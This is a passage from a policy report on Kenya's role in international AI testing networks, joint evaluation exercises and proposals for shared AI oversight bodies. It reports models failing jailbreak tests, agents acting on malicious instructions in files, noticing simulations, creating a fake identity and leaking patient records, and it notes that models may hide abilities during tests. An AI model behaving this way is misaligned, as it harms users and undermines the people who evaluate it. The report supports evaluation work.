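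A country that wants to test agents therefore needs controlled connections and live monitoring as well as computers and a list of tasks. It also needs staff who can stop every run at once, preserve the logs and contact the people affected. AISI had help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A new institute wouldn't have to build everything itself, because AISI publishes much of its software, including tools for isolating tests and recording calls to models, but it would still have to find security engineers and keep them on call while the agents run. The Swahili fraud test needs none of these safeguards, because the models only answer questions and have no tools.

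## The network of government AI testers, and Kenya's place in it

Kenya already does some of the AI testing that countries could divide among themselves. It is the only African member of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose institutes have tested AI models together three times. Kenyan staff have scored models' answers in Swahili and written fraud tests for AI agents. But membership gives Kenya no right to test a frontier model before its release.

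### What the ten members agreed to

Ten members launched the Network in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The American institute was its first chair, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, a fact sheet from NIST, the US standards agency.

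The network of government AI testers began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its mission statement (2024) describes it as "a forum that brings together technical expertise". The members "plan" to advance research, test models jointly, develop shared guidance, and involve countries at all levels of development. The words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" qualify all four plans, so a member can share nothing without breaking a commitment. The statement isn't a treaty, sets no fees, and doesn't give members access to developers' models or each other's results.

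The Network appears to have no common budget. Government agencies and charities pledged more than $11 million at the launch, but the money was for research on AI-generated content, and each donor controlled its own share. USAID, the American aid agency, promised $3.8 million of the total for work in its partner countries, but the US government closed USAID the following year.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, removed "safety" from the network's name and made Britain the coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented this as a sharper focus on the science of measurement. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) was blunter about US aims, saying that American participation is meant to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian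 influence" and that the US institute will keep advocating for US interests. The institute helped lead the 2024 pilot exercise but isn't listed as a participant in the two later ones.

Kenya's seat is a diplomatic one. Its special envoy on technology, Philip Thigo, represented it at the launch, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. Opoku's admiring article *What Kenya gets right on AI governance* describes the envoy's office as a diplomatic mission for emerging technologies inside the president's office and the foreign affairs department. Opoku argues that most African countries lack coordination, not resources. That may be true of winning seats on international bodies, but running the tests also takes engineers.

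### The three joint exercises

| | Pilot, late 2024 | Languages, early 2025 | Agents, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks, two for cyberattacks |
| Material | Three public tests, one of them in 14 languages | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts; ten languages, including English | 156 tasks in each of nine languages; 119 cyber tasks |
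| Who ran the tests | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia | Singapore for fraud and leaks; UK, EU and Australia for cyberattacks |
| Kenya's recorded part | None by name | Scoring and analysis in Kiswahili | Ten fraud tasks, scoring and analysis in Kiswahili, and help in analysing the cyber results |

The members used the pilot to check whether their results were comparable. In the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), three institutes gave one model the same school mathematics problems. The model first scored 89.9 per cent in Singapore's test and 96.4 per cent in the American one. The teams exchanged code and found that they had set different limits on the length of answers and extracted the final answers differently. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent. On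 a reading test, the scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7, partly because the American team had put more work into its instructions to the model. A government that receives only another country's score can't tell how much of it comes from choices like these.

The American team also ran a knowledge test in 14 languages. The model did much worse in Swahili and Yoruba than in English, but the worked examples in the prompts were all in English. The members concluded that native speakers could help make such tests fairer, which gave Kenya something to contribute.

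### Scoring answers in ten languages

The second exercise had a strand on cyberattacks, with more than 130,000 prompts and 40 agent tasks, according to Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Kenya's work was in the other strand, on languages, which Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe in full:

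1. The organisers took 699 English prompts from three public collections. They covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules.
2. The institutes translated the prompts, or had a machine do it, and native speakers checked the result. Some languages got only part of the set.
3. Singapore put the prompts to both models and had a third model judge whether each answer was acceptable.
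4. Each institute's staff judged the answers in one to three languages, following a guide from Singapore. Where a person and the judge model disagreed, the person's verdict counted.

On average, people found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Every language came within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English result. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. In Kiswahili, the two models also differed by up to 31 percentage points in one category. Both models handled privacy worse in English than in several other languages.

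The Kenyan team described how the Kiswahili answers went wrong. Models mixed in English, repeated the question, or explained part of an illegal procedure before declaring it illegal. One refused to reveal a secret word and revealed it in the same answer. The judge model also made mistakes, such as classing a reply that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as a non-refusal. These observations are useful to a developer, but the Kenyan section has no percentages of its own, so it's unclear how common each fault was. The Korean team, by contrast, counted 98 attacks that worked only in Korean and 29 that worked only in English.

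The judge model's verdicts differed from those of human scorers on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages, including Japanese, where they differed on 18.9 per cent. Kiswahili was not among the six, so a poor institute might be able to leave more of the Kiswahili scoring to a machine. However, the Japanese team pointed out that the human scorers could see the judge model's verdicts, which may have influenced them.

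Vij and colleagues list other limits. Most results come from a single run, few people scored each language, and a literal translation can change what a prompt tests. One prompt about infringing the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test misuse for the Canadian scorers, because the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Both models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about the models people use now.

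*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) uses the exercise as an example of joint testing of safeguards across languages and names Kenya among the participants. The brief comes from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading AI developers, which is outside the Network.

### Testing agents for fraud and leaks

For the third exercise, the institutes gave models simulated tools, such as email and bank transfers, and watched what the models did with them. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sets out three situations, each with its own standard of safe behaviour. The percentages combine the Kenyan team's figures for fraud and data leaks on tasks in Kiswahili. Model A is a larger closed model and Model B a smaller open-weight one.

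| Situation | Safe behaviour | Tasks | Model A passed | Model B passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for something harmful | Refuse | 93 | 33% | 13% |
| The request is harmless, but a file or web page contains a malicious instruction | Do the task and ignore the instruction | 38 | 79% | 32% |
| The request is harmless but vague or risky | Ask for clarification, or leave out sensitive details | 25 | 72% | 28% |
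| All tasks | | 156 | 51% | 20% |

Across all nine languages, Model A passed about 46 per cent of tasks and Model B about 23 per cent. With 156 tasks, the margin of error is up to 8 percentage points, so neither model was clearly better or worse in Kiswahili than on average. The 31-point gap between the two models in Kiswahili is far too large to be due to chance.

Not every failure was dangerous. In about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks in English, the agent failed because it couldn't operate the tools well enough to finish. The Kenyan team found that many of the leak tasks failed for technical reasons such as missing files. Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation, and one created a fake identity while advising that such simulations be used responsibly. Other failures were plainly about safety, as when Model A shared patients' records for "research purposes" without checking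 who was asking or whether the patients had agreed.

This time the organisers kept the judge models' verdicts off the main scoring sheet. One model's verdicts differed from the Kenyan scorers' on 38 per cent of tasks, and the other's differed on 42 per cent. We can't attribute all of the rise in disagreement since the second exercise to this change, because the judge models were different and an agent's actions are harder to judge than a written answer. But if the Kenyan scorers were right, a team in Nairobi that relied on either model would have misjudged about two tasks in five. People would still have to do most of the scoring, which was already the largest cost of the Swahili fraud test described earlier.

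The cyber strand had a different division of labour. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the tests. Kenya, Canada and South Korea joined them for the analysis. In the basic run, two models each had ten attempts at each of 119 tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At $2 per million tokens, that would cost at most about $12,000, so the price of computing probably isn't what kept Kenya from running the tests. A shortage of engineers who can set up and secure the test systems is a more likely reason.

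The analysis was useful because the raw scores were easy to misread. Doubling one model's token budget hardly improved its results, even though it had run out of tokens in about 81 per cent of its failed attempts at the harder set of tasks. Most of the tokens were therefore being used on unproductive attempts.

### How much Kenya designed

In the language exercise, Kenya mainly supplied skilled labour. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Singapore wrote the scoring guide, and Japan provided one of the sets of prompts and translated it for the others. All the teams discussed the definitions as they worked, which led to a "not applicable" label for answers that fitted neither verdict. Kenya may have influenced the rules then, but the report doesn't credit such changes to particular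 countries.

Kenya had more say in the agent exercise. The organisers took most of the tasks from public collections, but Kenya wrote ten new ones about fraud, including phishing and impersonation, along with the simulated tools they required. Those ten were about 13 per cent of the fraud tasks. The other teams then translated Kenya's tasks and scored the results in their own languages, so Kenya helped decide what every team tested. Singapore and Britain still led the two strands, and Kenya doesn't seem to have had a special say in the choice of models.

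Kenya is the only member with Swahili as a national language. This makes it useful but not irreplaceable, since Britain could hire Swahili speakers in London within weeks. Britain would have more trouble finding people who know how fraudsters in Mombasa currently work, so Kenya would have a stronger advantage if it wrote more of the tests instead of only scoring answers to tests that others had written.

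### Guidance for testers with few resources

In February 2026 the Network published eight points its members agreed on. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, one was that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently in each. The questions members left open included which tests to put first when money and staff are short.

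The Network completed its first full guidance document in time for a meeting in Seoul in July. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is for outside evaluators who use existing tests and have a computer score the answers. It builds on draft American guidance and takes them through the work in order:

- Decide what the test is for, and check that it measures that.
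- Try out a few questions by hand, adjust the instructions on a larger set, and report results only from questions kept aside until the end.
- Start with small runs to catch errors before paying for a large one.
- Keep complete logs, and compare the judge model's verdicts with people's on a sample.

A new institute could follow most of this with a few competent programmers. But the document leaves out tests of safeguards, tests of agents, and advice on writing new tests, which are the kinds of work Kenya contributed to the joint exercises. The document also leaves out how to interpret the results, and repeats that the right priorities for evaluators with few resources are "an open question".

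The French institute, INESIA, addressed that question in a separate paper. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises its advice. INESIA recommends that evaluators first establish who will use the result, for what decision, and which findings would change it. They should then begin with light tests, go deeper only if these find something, and state the limits of the work.

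Suppose Kenya's central bank has to decide whether banks may use a chatbot, and its testers begin with 30 requests for help with fraud. If the chatbot gives bad answers to one in ten such requests, the testers have a 96 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If it gives bad answers to one in a hundred, the chance is only 26 per cent. A bad answer in the first batch would justify a larger test or a refusal, but 30 good answers would be weak grounds for approval. INESIA's method saves money when faults are common, but testers still need a large test to find rare and serious ones.

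### Washington's request about British testers

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Press reports in October said the White House had reversed the request.

Britain was in a better position than almost any other country to resist. Its institute already tested some models before their release, and it was coordinating the Network. But this gave Britain no right to access the next model. Its access depended on the companies' cooperation, and the companies depend on the US government's goodwill. The Network had no rule that Britain could invoke, and the country making the request was itself a member.

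Even a temporary delay matters, because a review in Washington would use up time before release. With the same release date, the British testers would have had fewer days to test, or none.

The reversal suggests that Britain had some leverage. Its testers find faults that American companies want to fix, and its security services work closely with American ones. The White House may also have had reasons unrelated to Britain. Either way, a country that tests few models and has no such ties could expect less effort on its behalf. If a government asked developers to keep their models from Kenyan testers, the developers would lose some knowledge of Kiswahili and local fraud, but they could probably still release the models on schedule.

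Once Kenyan testers have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can take it away from them. That makes work on open-weight models the safest basis for a Kenyan role, even though these models lag behind the best closed ones. Kenya has no treaty to protect its place, as Russia does in ITER, and the developers don't yet need its work.

### Other routes for Kenya

Kenya has also been looking for partners outside the Network. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reports that in September 2026 it was working on an AI safety declaration with Australia, Britain and other countries, with a particular interest in protecting children. Whitehead's *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Kenya signed a joint declaration with Anthropic on responsible AI and research the same month, days after the company had named Kenya in a report on threats.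 A direct agreement with a developer could offer access that the Network can't, but it would also make Kenya dependent on a company it might one day need to criticise.

The United Nations has concentrated on skills. Its scientific panel devoted a brief to AI capacity-building in November 2026. According to JKUAT, a Kenyan university, centres from four continents had launched a UN-supported network for AI capacity-building in Geneva that July, with JKUAT's own centre as a founding member. Thigo had opened the centre seven months earlier. The centre could train the engineers that Kenya's testing team needs, if somebody pays for them. The network responds to the UN Secretary-General's recommendations on financing AI development, but these don't oblige any government to contribute.

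The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, also in July, offered Kenya a seat but no power over developers.

### The four questions

The founding documents set no membership fee, so Kenya's cost is mainly the salaries of the people who translate, score and write. The contributor lists for the two later exercises seem to follow the order of the members. If so, the same four people contributed for Kenya both times. If two of them left for better-paid jobs, Kenya would lose half its experience of joint testing.

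Kenya sees the models' answers in Kiswahili, the agents' recorded actions and the other teams' findings. Much of this eventually reaches the public, but Kenya gets it earlier and in more detail. It has no right to see a developer's training records or an unreleased model.

Other members rely on Kenya for judgements in Kiswahili, and they all used its fraud tasks in the agent exercise. No developer has to wait for either before releasing a model.

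Kenya decides how to score test results in its own language and helps settle the wording of joint guidance. It can also propose tests, as it did with the ten fraud tasks. Neither Kenya nor the Network can decide whether a training run goes ahead or a model is released.

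## Proposals for shared AI institutions and the place they give poorer countries

Governments and researchers have proposed international bodies with more money or authority than the Network. Many of these proposals are called a "CERN for AI", which can mean a European rival to OpenAI, a single developer for the whole world, or a laboratory that studies other developers' models. An "IAEA for AI" usually means an inspectorate. A poorer country's role in such a body would depend largely on whether the body builds AI models or oversees the companies that build them.

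### Four models from 2023

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues compared four kinds of body that governments might create:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would help experts reach agreement on risks and opportunities, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. The UN's scientific panel on AI now does some of this work.
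- An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or acquire advanced AI and spread access to it, especially in countries that the market serves badly.
- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models so that they could work on safety. The comparison here was with CERN and ITER.

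Only the governance organisation would oversee developers. It would also give countries with little computing power more authority than the other institutions would, because a government can vote on standards without owning chips. The Collaborative would treat these countries mainly as recipients, and they could lack the infrastructure and skills to use what they received.

Two of the survey's co-authors, Miles Brundage and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, have since supported projects that would build models.

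### Three projects that would build models

One European plan, *CERN for AI*, comes from the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank. In it, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues propose spending €30–35 billion on computing over three years, with one centre for researchers and up to five for chips. Their main reason is that nobody has worked out how to make frontier AI safe, and they don't think Europe can leave that problem to foreign companies or rely on regulation alone. The project would therefore build its own trustworthy models.

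The budget, spread evenly over the three years, is roughly eight times what CERN's members pay annually. But the total would buy only about one 1-gigawatt data centre, which Epoch AI estimates would cost $38 billion.

Countries outside the EU could become partners if they were "like-minded", and the participating governments and businesses would share the benefits. If the project charged partners in proportion to national income, as CERN does, Kenya, whose economy is roughly 0.6 per cent of the size of the EU's, would owe about €65 million a year. As an associate paying a tenth of the full contribution, the rate at CERN, it would owe €6.5 million and have no vote. The same money would pay for about two hundred test suites like the Swahili fraud test described earlier.

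*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) addresses middle powers, which it calls "AI bridge powers". It argues that these countries are vulnerable whether or not they adopt American or Chinese AI. If they adopt it, the supplier can restrict the service, copy their data or worsen the terms, and if they avoid it, their economies and armed forces fall behind. According to the paper, a joint project would let them avoid both risks by pooling chips, data and researchers. Of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

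Computing power is the weak point of the plan. According to a projection in the blueprint, the cost of a leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the cluster it runs on from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. The resources the partners could use include five planned European "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 AI chips by 2027. If each chip did the work of two H100s, five sites of the minimum size would equal a million H100s. OpenAI already had the equivalent of 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Abecassis and colleagues accept that the partners can't match American spending in the short term, but they expect careful choices of research to make up some of the difference, as happened at DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France.

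A country without chips or famous researchers has little to contribute, but it might supply labour. Developers pay experts to label and correct training data, and the blueprint proposes sharing that cost. Teachers or nurses in Senegal could do some of this work, but that would help build a model without giving Senegal a role in checking one. A poorer country that did not join could at least buy from a third supplier, and having that option might get it better terms from the other two.

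In the blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues also warn that countries may not be able to rely on open-weight models for their testing work. They expect security agencies to press developers not to release these models as their abilities approach those that make governments guard closed models. If that happens, testers in Nairobi could keep the models they had already downloaded, but would learn less and less about the frontier from them.

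Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, has the largest ambition. In the version set out by Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, a growing coalition of companies and countries would merge their work into one civilian project:

1. They would design and build highly secure chips and data centres.
2. They would work together on safety, and agree on a plan for going well beyond human intelligence without losing control.
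3. They would carry out the plan.
4. They would distribute "distilled" versions of the result, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one, around the world.

Security comes first because without it somebody would probably steal whatever the project built. Brundage's practical argument for merging is that companies with similar abilities can't risk pausing, while a single project far ahead of the others could take its time over safety. The moral argument is that everyone is exposed to the risks of superhuman AI, so everyone deserves compensation and the developers should answer to humanity as a whole.

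That principle is generous, but it treats poorer countries mainly as beneficiaries. Brundage's definition leaves open how many countries would take part and how they would make decisions. A single dominant developer would have no close rival to expose its mistakes, which makes outside checks more important. Brundage relies partly on the staff, who should be able to disprove any false statement by the leadership. Employees from many countries would be more convincing witnesses than employees from one. But to limit leaks, he also suggests testing a system in which each person knows only some of the project's technical secrets, and he concedes that taking this too far could make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project.

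### A shared laboratory for safety research

Chatham House, a British foreign affairs institute, has examined a more modest CERN for AI, which would study safety but not build frontier models. It would have its own data centres and produce things companies have little reason to pay for, such as public reliability tests, auditing tools and data for detecting bias. Because governments would fund it directly, it could offer researchers an alternative to working for a large technology company.

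This version gives scientists from poorer countries the clearest role. They could use the shared computers, as physicists from small universities can use the LHC's data, and the laboratory might negotiate access to closed models for all its researchers. A developer might answer a request from an international laboratory with thirty member governments even if it would ignore one from a university in Lusaka.

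The laboratory would still have to ask. Without a legal duty to share information, like the one in aerospace, developers could decide what its researchers saw and when. Chatham House raises several other difficulties:

- Safety researchers might learn less in a separate laboratory than they would beside the people building the newest models.
- Large technology companies could gain too much influence over it.
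- Researchers might need copies of models to design good tests, which would increase the risk of theft.
- Some dangers become apparent only when people use a model for a particular purpose.

| Proposal | Main purpose | Members | Money | Likely place for a country that can pay little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juijn and colleagues | Build trustworthy models | The EU and like-minded partners | €30–35 billion over three years | Junior partner, if the members accept it |
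| Abecassis and colleagues | Build frontier models | Middle powers | Tens of billions of dollars for infrastructure | Supplier of data or skilled labour; customer |
| Brundage | Build superhuman AI after work on security and safety | A growing group of companies and countries | Pooled by the members | Recipient of smaller models; some staff |
| Chatham House | Research safety and negotiate access to models | Governments | Direct government contributions | Researchers with access to shared computers |

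### Does a laboratory distract from inspection?

*Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who then led OpenAI, proposed an inspectorate like the IAEA for the most powerful AI projects. It would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they used or released a model. Such an inspectorate could also enforce red lines, or acts forbidden to every developer, such as releasing a model that can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon.

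The case against a CERN for AI is that it would use up the money, specialists and political attention that an inspectorate needs. Governments would rather open laboratories than confront powerful companies, so ministers might fund the laboratory and claim to have dealt with the problem. Scientists there could publish an alarming result about a closed model, but they couldn't stop its release. If the laboratory built its own frontier models, inspectors would have to monitor it too, and existing companies would have another competitor to stay ahead of. Chatham House makes a milder version of this argument, warning that a focus on technical fixes could distract from regulation and accountability.

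Defenders of a laboratory can reply that inspectors need a scientific base. The IAEA has laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, that analyse the samples its inspectors collect. AI inspectors don't yet have comparable methods for examining a frontier training run, and researchers can't always tell whether a model is hiding an ability during a test. A red line on help with biological weapons is hard to enforce until that help can be measured reliably.

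The reply is convincing, but it justifies a much smaller laboratory than most of these plans describe. By the earlier estimate, inspectors could re-run a sample of a training run the size of Grok 4's on 1,000 chips in six weeks, for about $2 million. Developing such methods would take more chips than using them once, but far fewer than the hundreds of thousands needed to compete with OpenAI. Inspectors could begin with work that needs no new science, such as comparing a developer's test logs with its promises, while the laboratory developed the other methods.

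A laboratory and an inspectorate are more useful to a less-resourced country together than apart. The laboratory can train people who would otherwise have nowhere to learn, and the inspectorate gives them a job in which their findings have consequences. Without the inspectorate, a Kenyan engineer might write an excellent test at the laboratory, but no developer would have to use it.

### Systems that a country can use but not govern

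Even a successful inspectorate could leave poorer countries using verification systems they cannot govern. Suppose every AI chip could issue a signed certificate of the work it had done. A Zambian official could check on a laptop that the certificate was genuine and that it showed a training run below the agreed limit. But the official could not find out whether the certificate measured the right thing. An American company would have designed the chip, a few powerful governments would have chosen the limit, and whoever held the signing keys could stop sending certificates to Zambia.

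Members of the test-ban organisation are in a better position because they receive the raw recordings and help set the organisation's policy. A comparable AI system would have to give every member access to the evidence behind a certificate, as far as trade secrets allow, and a vote on changes to the rules and software. Each country would also need people who understood those changes, since a government with no cryptographer would have to rely on someone else's advice about whether an update was safe.

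Poorer countries might reasonably accept such a system even though they can't influence its certificates, because the alternative is relying on press releases they can't check. The arrangement risks becoming permanent, however, since replacing the hardware in every large data centre to satisfy latecomers would be very expensive. Countries that want a say therefore need it while engineers are still designing the system.

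### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

The other proposals have not been implemented, but China has persuaded 37 other countries to join the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it designed. Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Its headquarters will be in Shanghai.

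*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists those 29 countries and eight that joined soon afterwards. Of the 37, 16 are in Asia (where SESEC counts Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The list includes Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States, India or any EU member. Kenya is the only country on it that also belongs to the Network.

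Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported that China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November. Three days later, according to Xinhua, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China was the first to ratify it and that WAICO had 38 founding members. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications.

#### Voting and dues

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the WAICO agreement article by article. A Council of the member states makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council must first try to reach consensus. If it can't, a proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting, and at least two-thirds of all members must attend. If all 38 countries ratify, at least 26 must attend. At a meeting of 26 where everyone votes, 18 votes are enough to pass a proposal, so thirteen African members voting together could block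 it. If only three countries ratify, two members could form a quorum, and Magliveras warns that WAICO would then be little more than a bilateral arrangement.

The rules therefore give China no veto. Its influence will come from being the host, the founder and the only member with several frontier developers.

The Council will base each country's dues on its class in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which has a special class for the least developed countries. It may also consider each country's level of development and ability to pay. WAICO can earn money from joint projects and, if the Council approves, accept gifts from companies and individuals, provided that these don't distort its purposes. Company gifts may do little harm in an organisation that promotes AI, but an inspectorate that took money from the companies it inspected would have a conflict of interest.

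Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, recommends a stricter financial test: any international AI organisation should be able to do its core work even if all voluntary contributions stopped. SESAME would have struggled to pass because it depended on donors for most of its first beamlines. Lawfare also suggests leniency towards members that can't pay in full, and penalties that the organisation can use to enforce its rules.

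#### Whether WAICO will test anything

The functions that Magliveras lists for WAICO cover only civilian AI. They include matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, building skills, encouraging open-source software, and coordinating rules and technical standards. The Foreign Ministry spokesman likewise promised a focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the global South. One of WAICO's purposes is to address the risks of AI, but the listed functions do not include testing models, auditing developers or inspecting data centres.

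Members could move towards oversight later, since the Council may set up subsidiary bodies. A working group on standards could write Swahili or Portuguese tests for models and run them on China's open-weight models. Inspecting a developer would be much harder, because it would require the developer's consent or a law in the developer's country, and most leading developers are in a country that hasn't joined.

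Many members' first priority is access to AI. At the conference in Shanghai, Cambodia's prime minister asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power for developing countries, according to Caixin Global (2026). WAICO may well help with that. However, SESEC points out that most members have limited technical abilities, and questions whether the organisation will produce real pluralism or simply spread Chinese-led standards. Even if members have equal votes, a government will find it hard to disagree with the country that supplies its models, training and draft standards.

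### Where the comparisons mislead

People use "CERN for AI" to describe bodies that would race against the leading companies, absorb them or study them, so a minister could endorse the phrase without choosing among these roles. Brundage wonders whether to keep using the term. Airbus is a closer precedent than CERN for the middle-power blueprint, which also mentions it. European governments backed Airbus to compete with American aircraft makers, and the work went mainly to countries that already had an aircraft industry.

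CERN also studies questions on which governments rarely have opposing interests. Knowing the mass of the Higgs boson, for example, gives no country a commercial or military advantage, so CERN's members can publish what they find. AI developers earn money from their secrets, and publishing some of their results would help criminals. Chatham House adds that AI safety involves values and social effects as well as technical questions, and a laboratory of engineers may not be the right place to settle questions about values and social effects.

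Chatham House is less convincing when it presents CERN as insulated from politics. It cites the 2022 suspension of Russia's observer status as evidence that the Council can protect the laboratory from a state's actions. That ability may be a good reason to copy CERN's constitution, but the Russian institutes later lost their place in the experiments too.

Besides the problems that Hatz collected, the nuclear comparison leaves out what countries get in return for accepting inspections. The IAEA checks that countries don't build weapons, but it also helps them use nuclear technology for medicine, farming and power, so a poor country gains something by joining. An AI inspectorate that only carried out inspections would offer such a country safety, which it would get whether or not it joined. WAICO, by contrast, helps its members but doesn't inspect them.

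### What nobody has yet proposed

Researchers and organisations have separately drawn up many of the parts of a shared oversight body. Shavit has described a chip register and inspectors, and the Federation of American Scientists has described a way to assign independent auditors. Chatham House has suggested shared computers and joint negotiation for access to closed models. Ho and colleagues outlined an organisation that would set and monitor standards, and WAICO already has dues that take ability to pay into account.

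None of these proposals appears to credit a country's testing work against its dues, as CERN credited India's power supplies and magnets. Nor do they seem to reserve tasks for poorer countries so that other members must rely on their results, or to pair new AI institutes with established ones for long enough to train a team. The largest gap is in access, where a shared body would need a rule for what happens when a developer's home government tells it to keep outside testers away, as the White House briefly did with British testers in September 2026.

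## Applying the physics arrangements to AI oversight: a worked scheme and its difficulties

Nine arrangements, from CERN to the Network of AI testers, differ widely in what a country pays, sees, does and decides:

| Case | What it pays | What it sees | What work others rely on | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN associate member | At least a tenth of a full share, with a minimum of CHF 1 million | Council business outside closed sessions | None required | Nothing |
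| University in ATLAS | About CHF 10,000 a year per PhD author, an entry fee and staff time | The detector's data before publication | Shifts, data checks, upkeep of its own parts | One vote in the collaboration |
| India, building the LHC | Equipment and labour, half of it credited | The magnets' full test history | Magnet tests and protection equipment | Order of tests and the first verdict on each magnet |
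| Ghana, at Kuntunse | A dish, a site and staff | All its dish's data | None yet | The use of its dish |
| SESAME member | Annual dues | Its own scientists' results | Little, except from Jordan | The laboratory's plans and budget, with the others |
| ITER member | One eleventh of construction (EU five elevenths) | The design of the whole machine | Components that no other member is making | A Council seat; the main decisions are unanimous |
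| Test-ban member | From about $1,400 a year | All raw data | Stations, if it hosts any | Its own verdict on each event |
| Argentina or Brazil in ABACC | Money and inspectors' time | The other country's nuclear plants | Inspections | Half of the commission |
| Kenya in the Network | Staff time | Answers, agents' logs and other teams' findings | Kiswahili scoring and some fraud tests | Scoring in Kiswahili, and a say in joint guidance |

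A country's membership fee is a poor guide to what it gets in return. India pays CERN millions of francs a year and has no vote, while the poorest members of the test-ban treaty receive every recording for a token fee.

The countries with a real role did regular work that others depended on. CERN could not install a magnet until the largely Indian team had tested it, and ABACC could not inspect a Brazilian plant without Argentine inspectors. The people doing this work also saw the evidence firsthand. By contrast, Ghana has the trained people and the data but no network that depends on its observations yet, and a CERN associate has a seat but no assigned work.

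The successful cases differ in what protects a country's place. ITER's members have a treaty with no procedure for expulsion. Argentina or Brazil would lose access to the other's nuclear plants if it shut the inspectors out. India was protected only by CERN's shortage of staff, and that protection ended once the last magnet had passed its tests.

In all the physics and nuclear cases, the participants also controlled what they were building or inspecting.

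### An illustrative oversight body

This section describes an illustrative body that nobody has proposed in this form, and its figures are assumptions. Its budget is $100 million a year, somewhat less than the test-ban organisation's $139 million.

| Spending | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| 200 evaluators, auditors and engineers at $200,000 each | 40 |
| Computing | 25 |
| Secure test sites and live monitoring | 15 |
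| Twinning: 20 pairs of institutes at $600,000 each | 12 |
| Management, translation, legal work and a reserve | 8 |
| Total | 100 |

The computing budget would pay for re-running samples of six training runs the size of Grok 4's, at about $2 million for each run's samples, and leave $13 million for testing models.

#### What a minimum payment does

Suppose members share the $100 million budget in proportion to national income, as CERN's do. A country with an economy the size of the Philippines' would owe roughly 0.5 per cent. It would pay about $500,000 as a full member, or about $50,000 as an associate under CERN's 10 per cent rule.

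CERN also has a minimum payment, which is about 0.08 per cent of its full members' total payments. The same proportion of $100 million is about $81,000. If the founders copied CERN's dollar amount instead, the minimum would be about $1 million.

| Share of the budget | Full share | A tenth | With an $81,000 minimum | With a $1 million minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5,000,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
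| 0.5% | $500,000 | $50,000 | $81,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | $100,000 | $10,000 | $81,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.01% | $10,000 | $1,000 | $81,000 | $1,000,000 |

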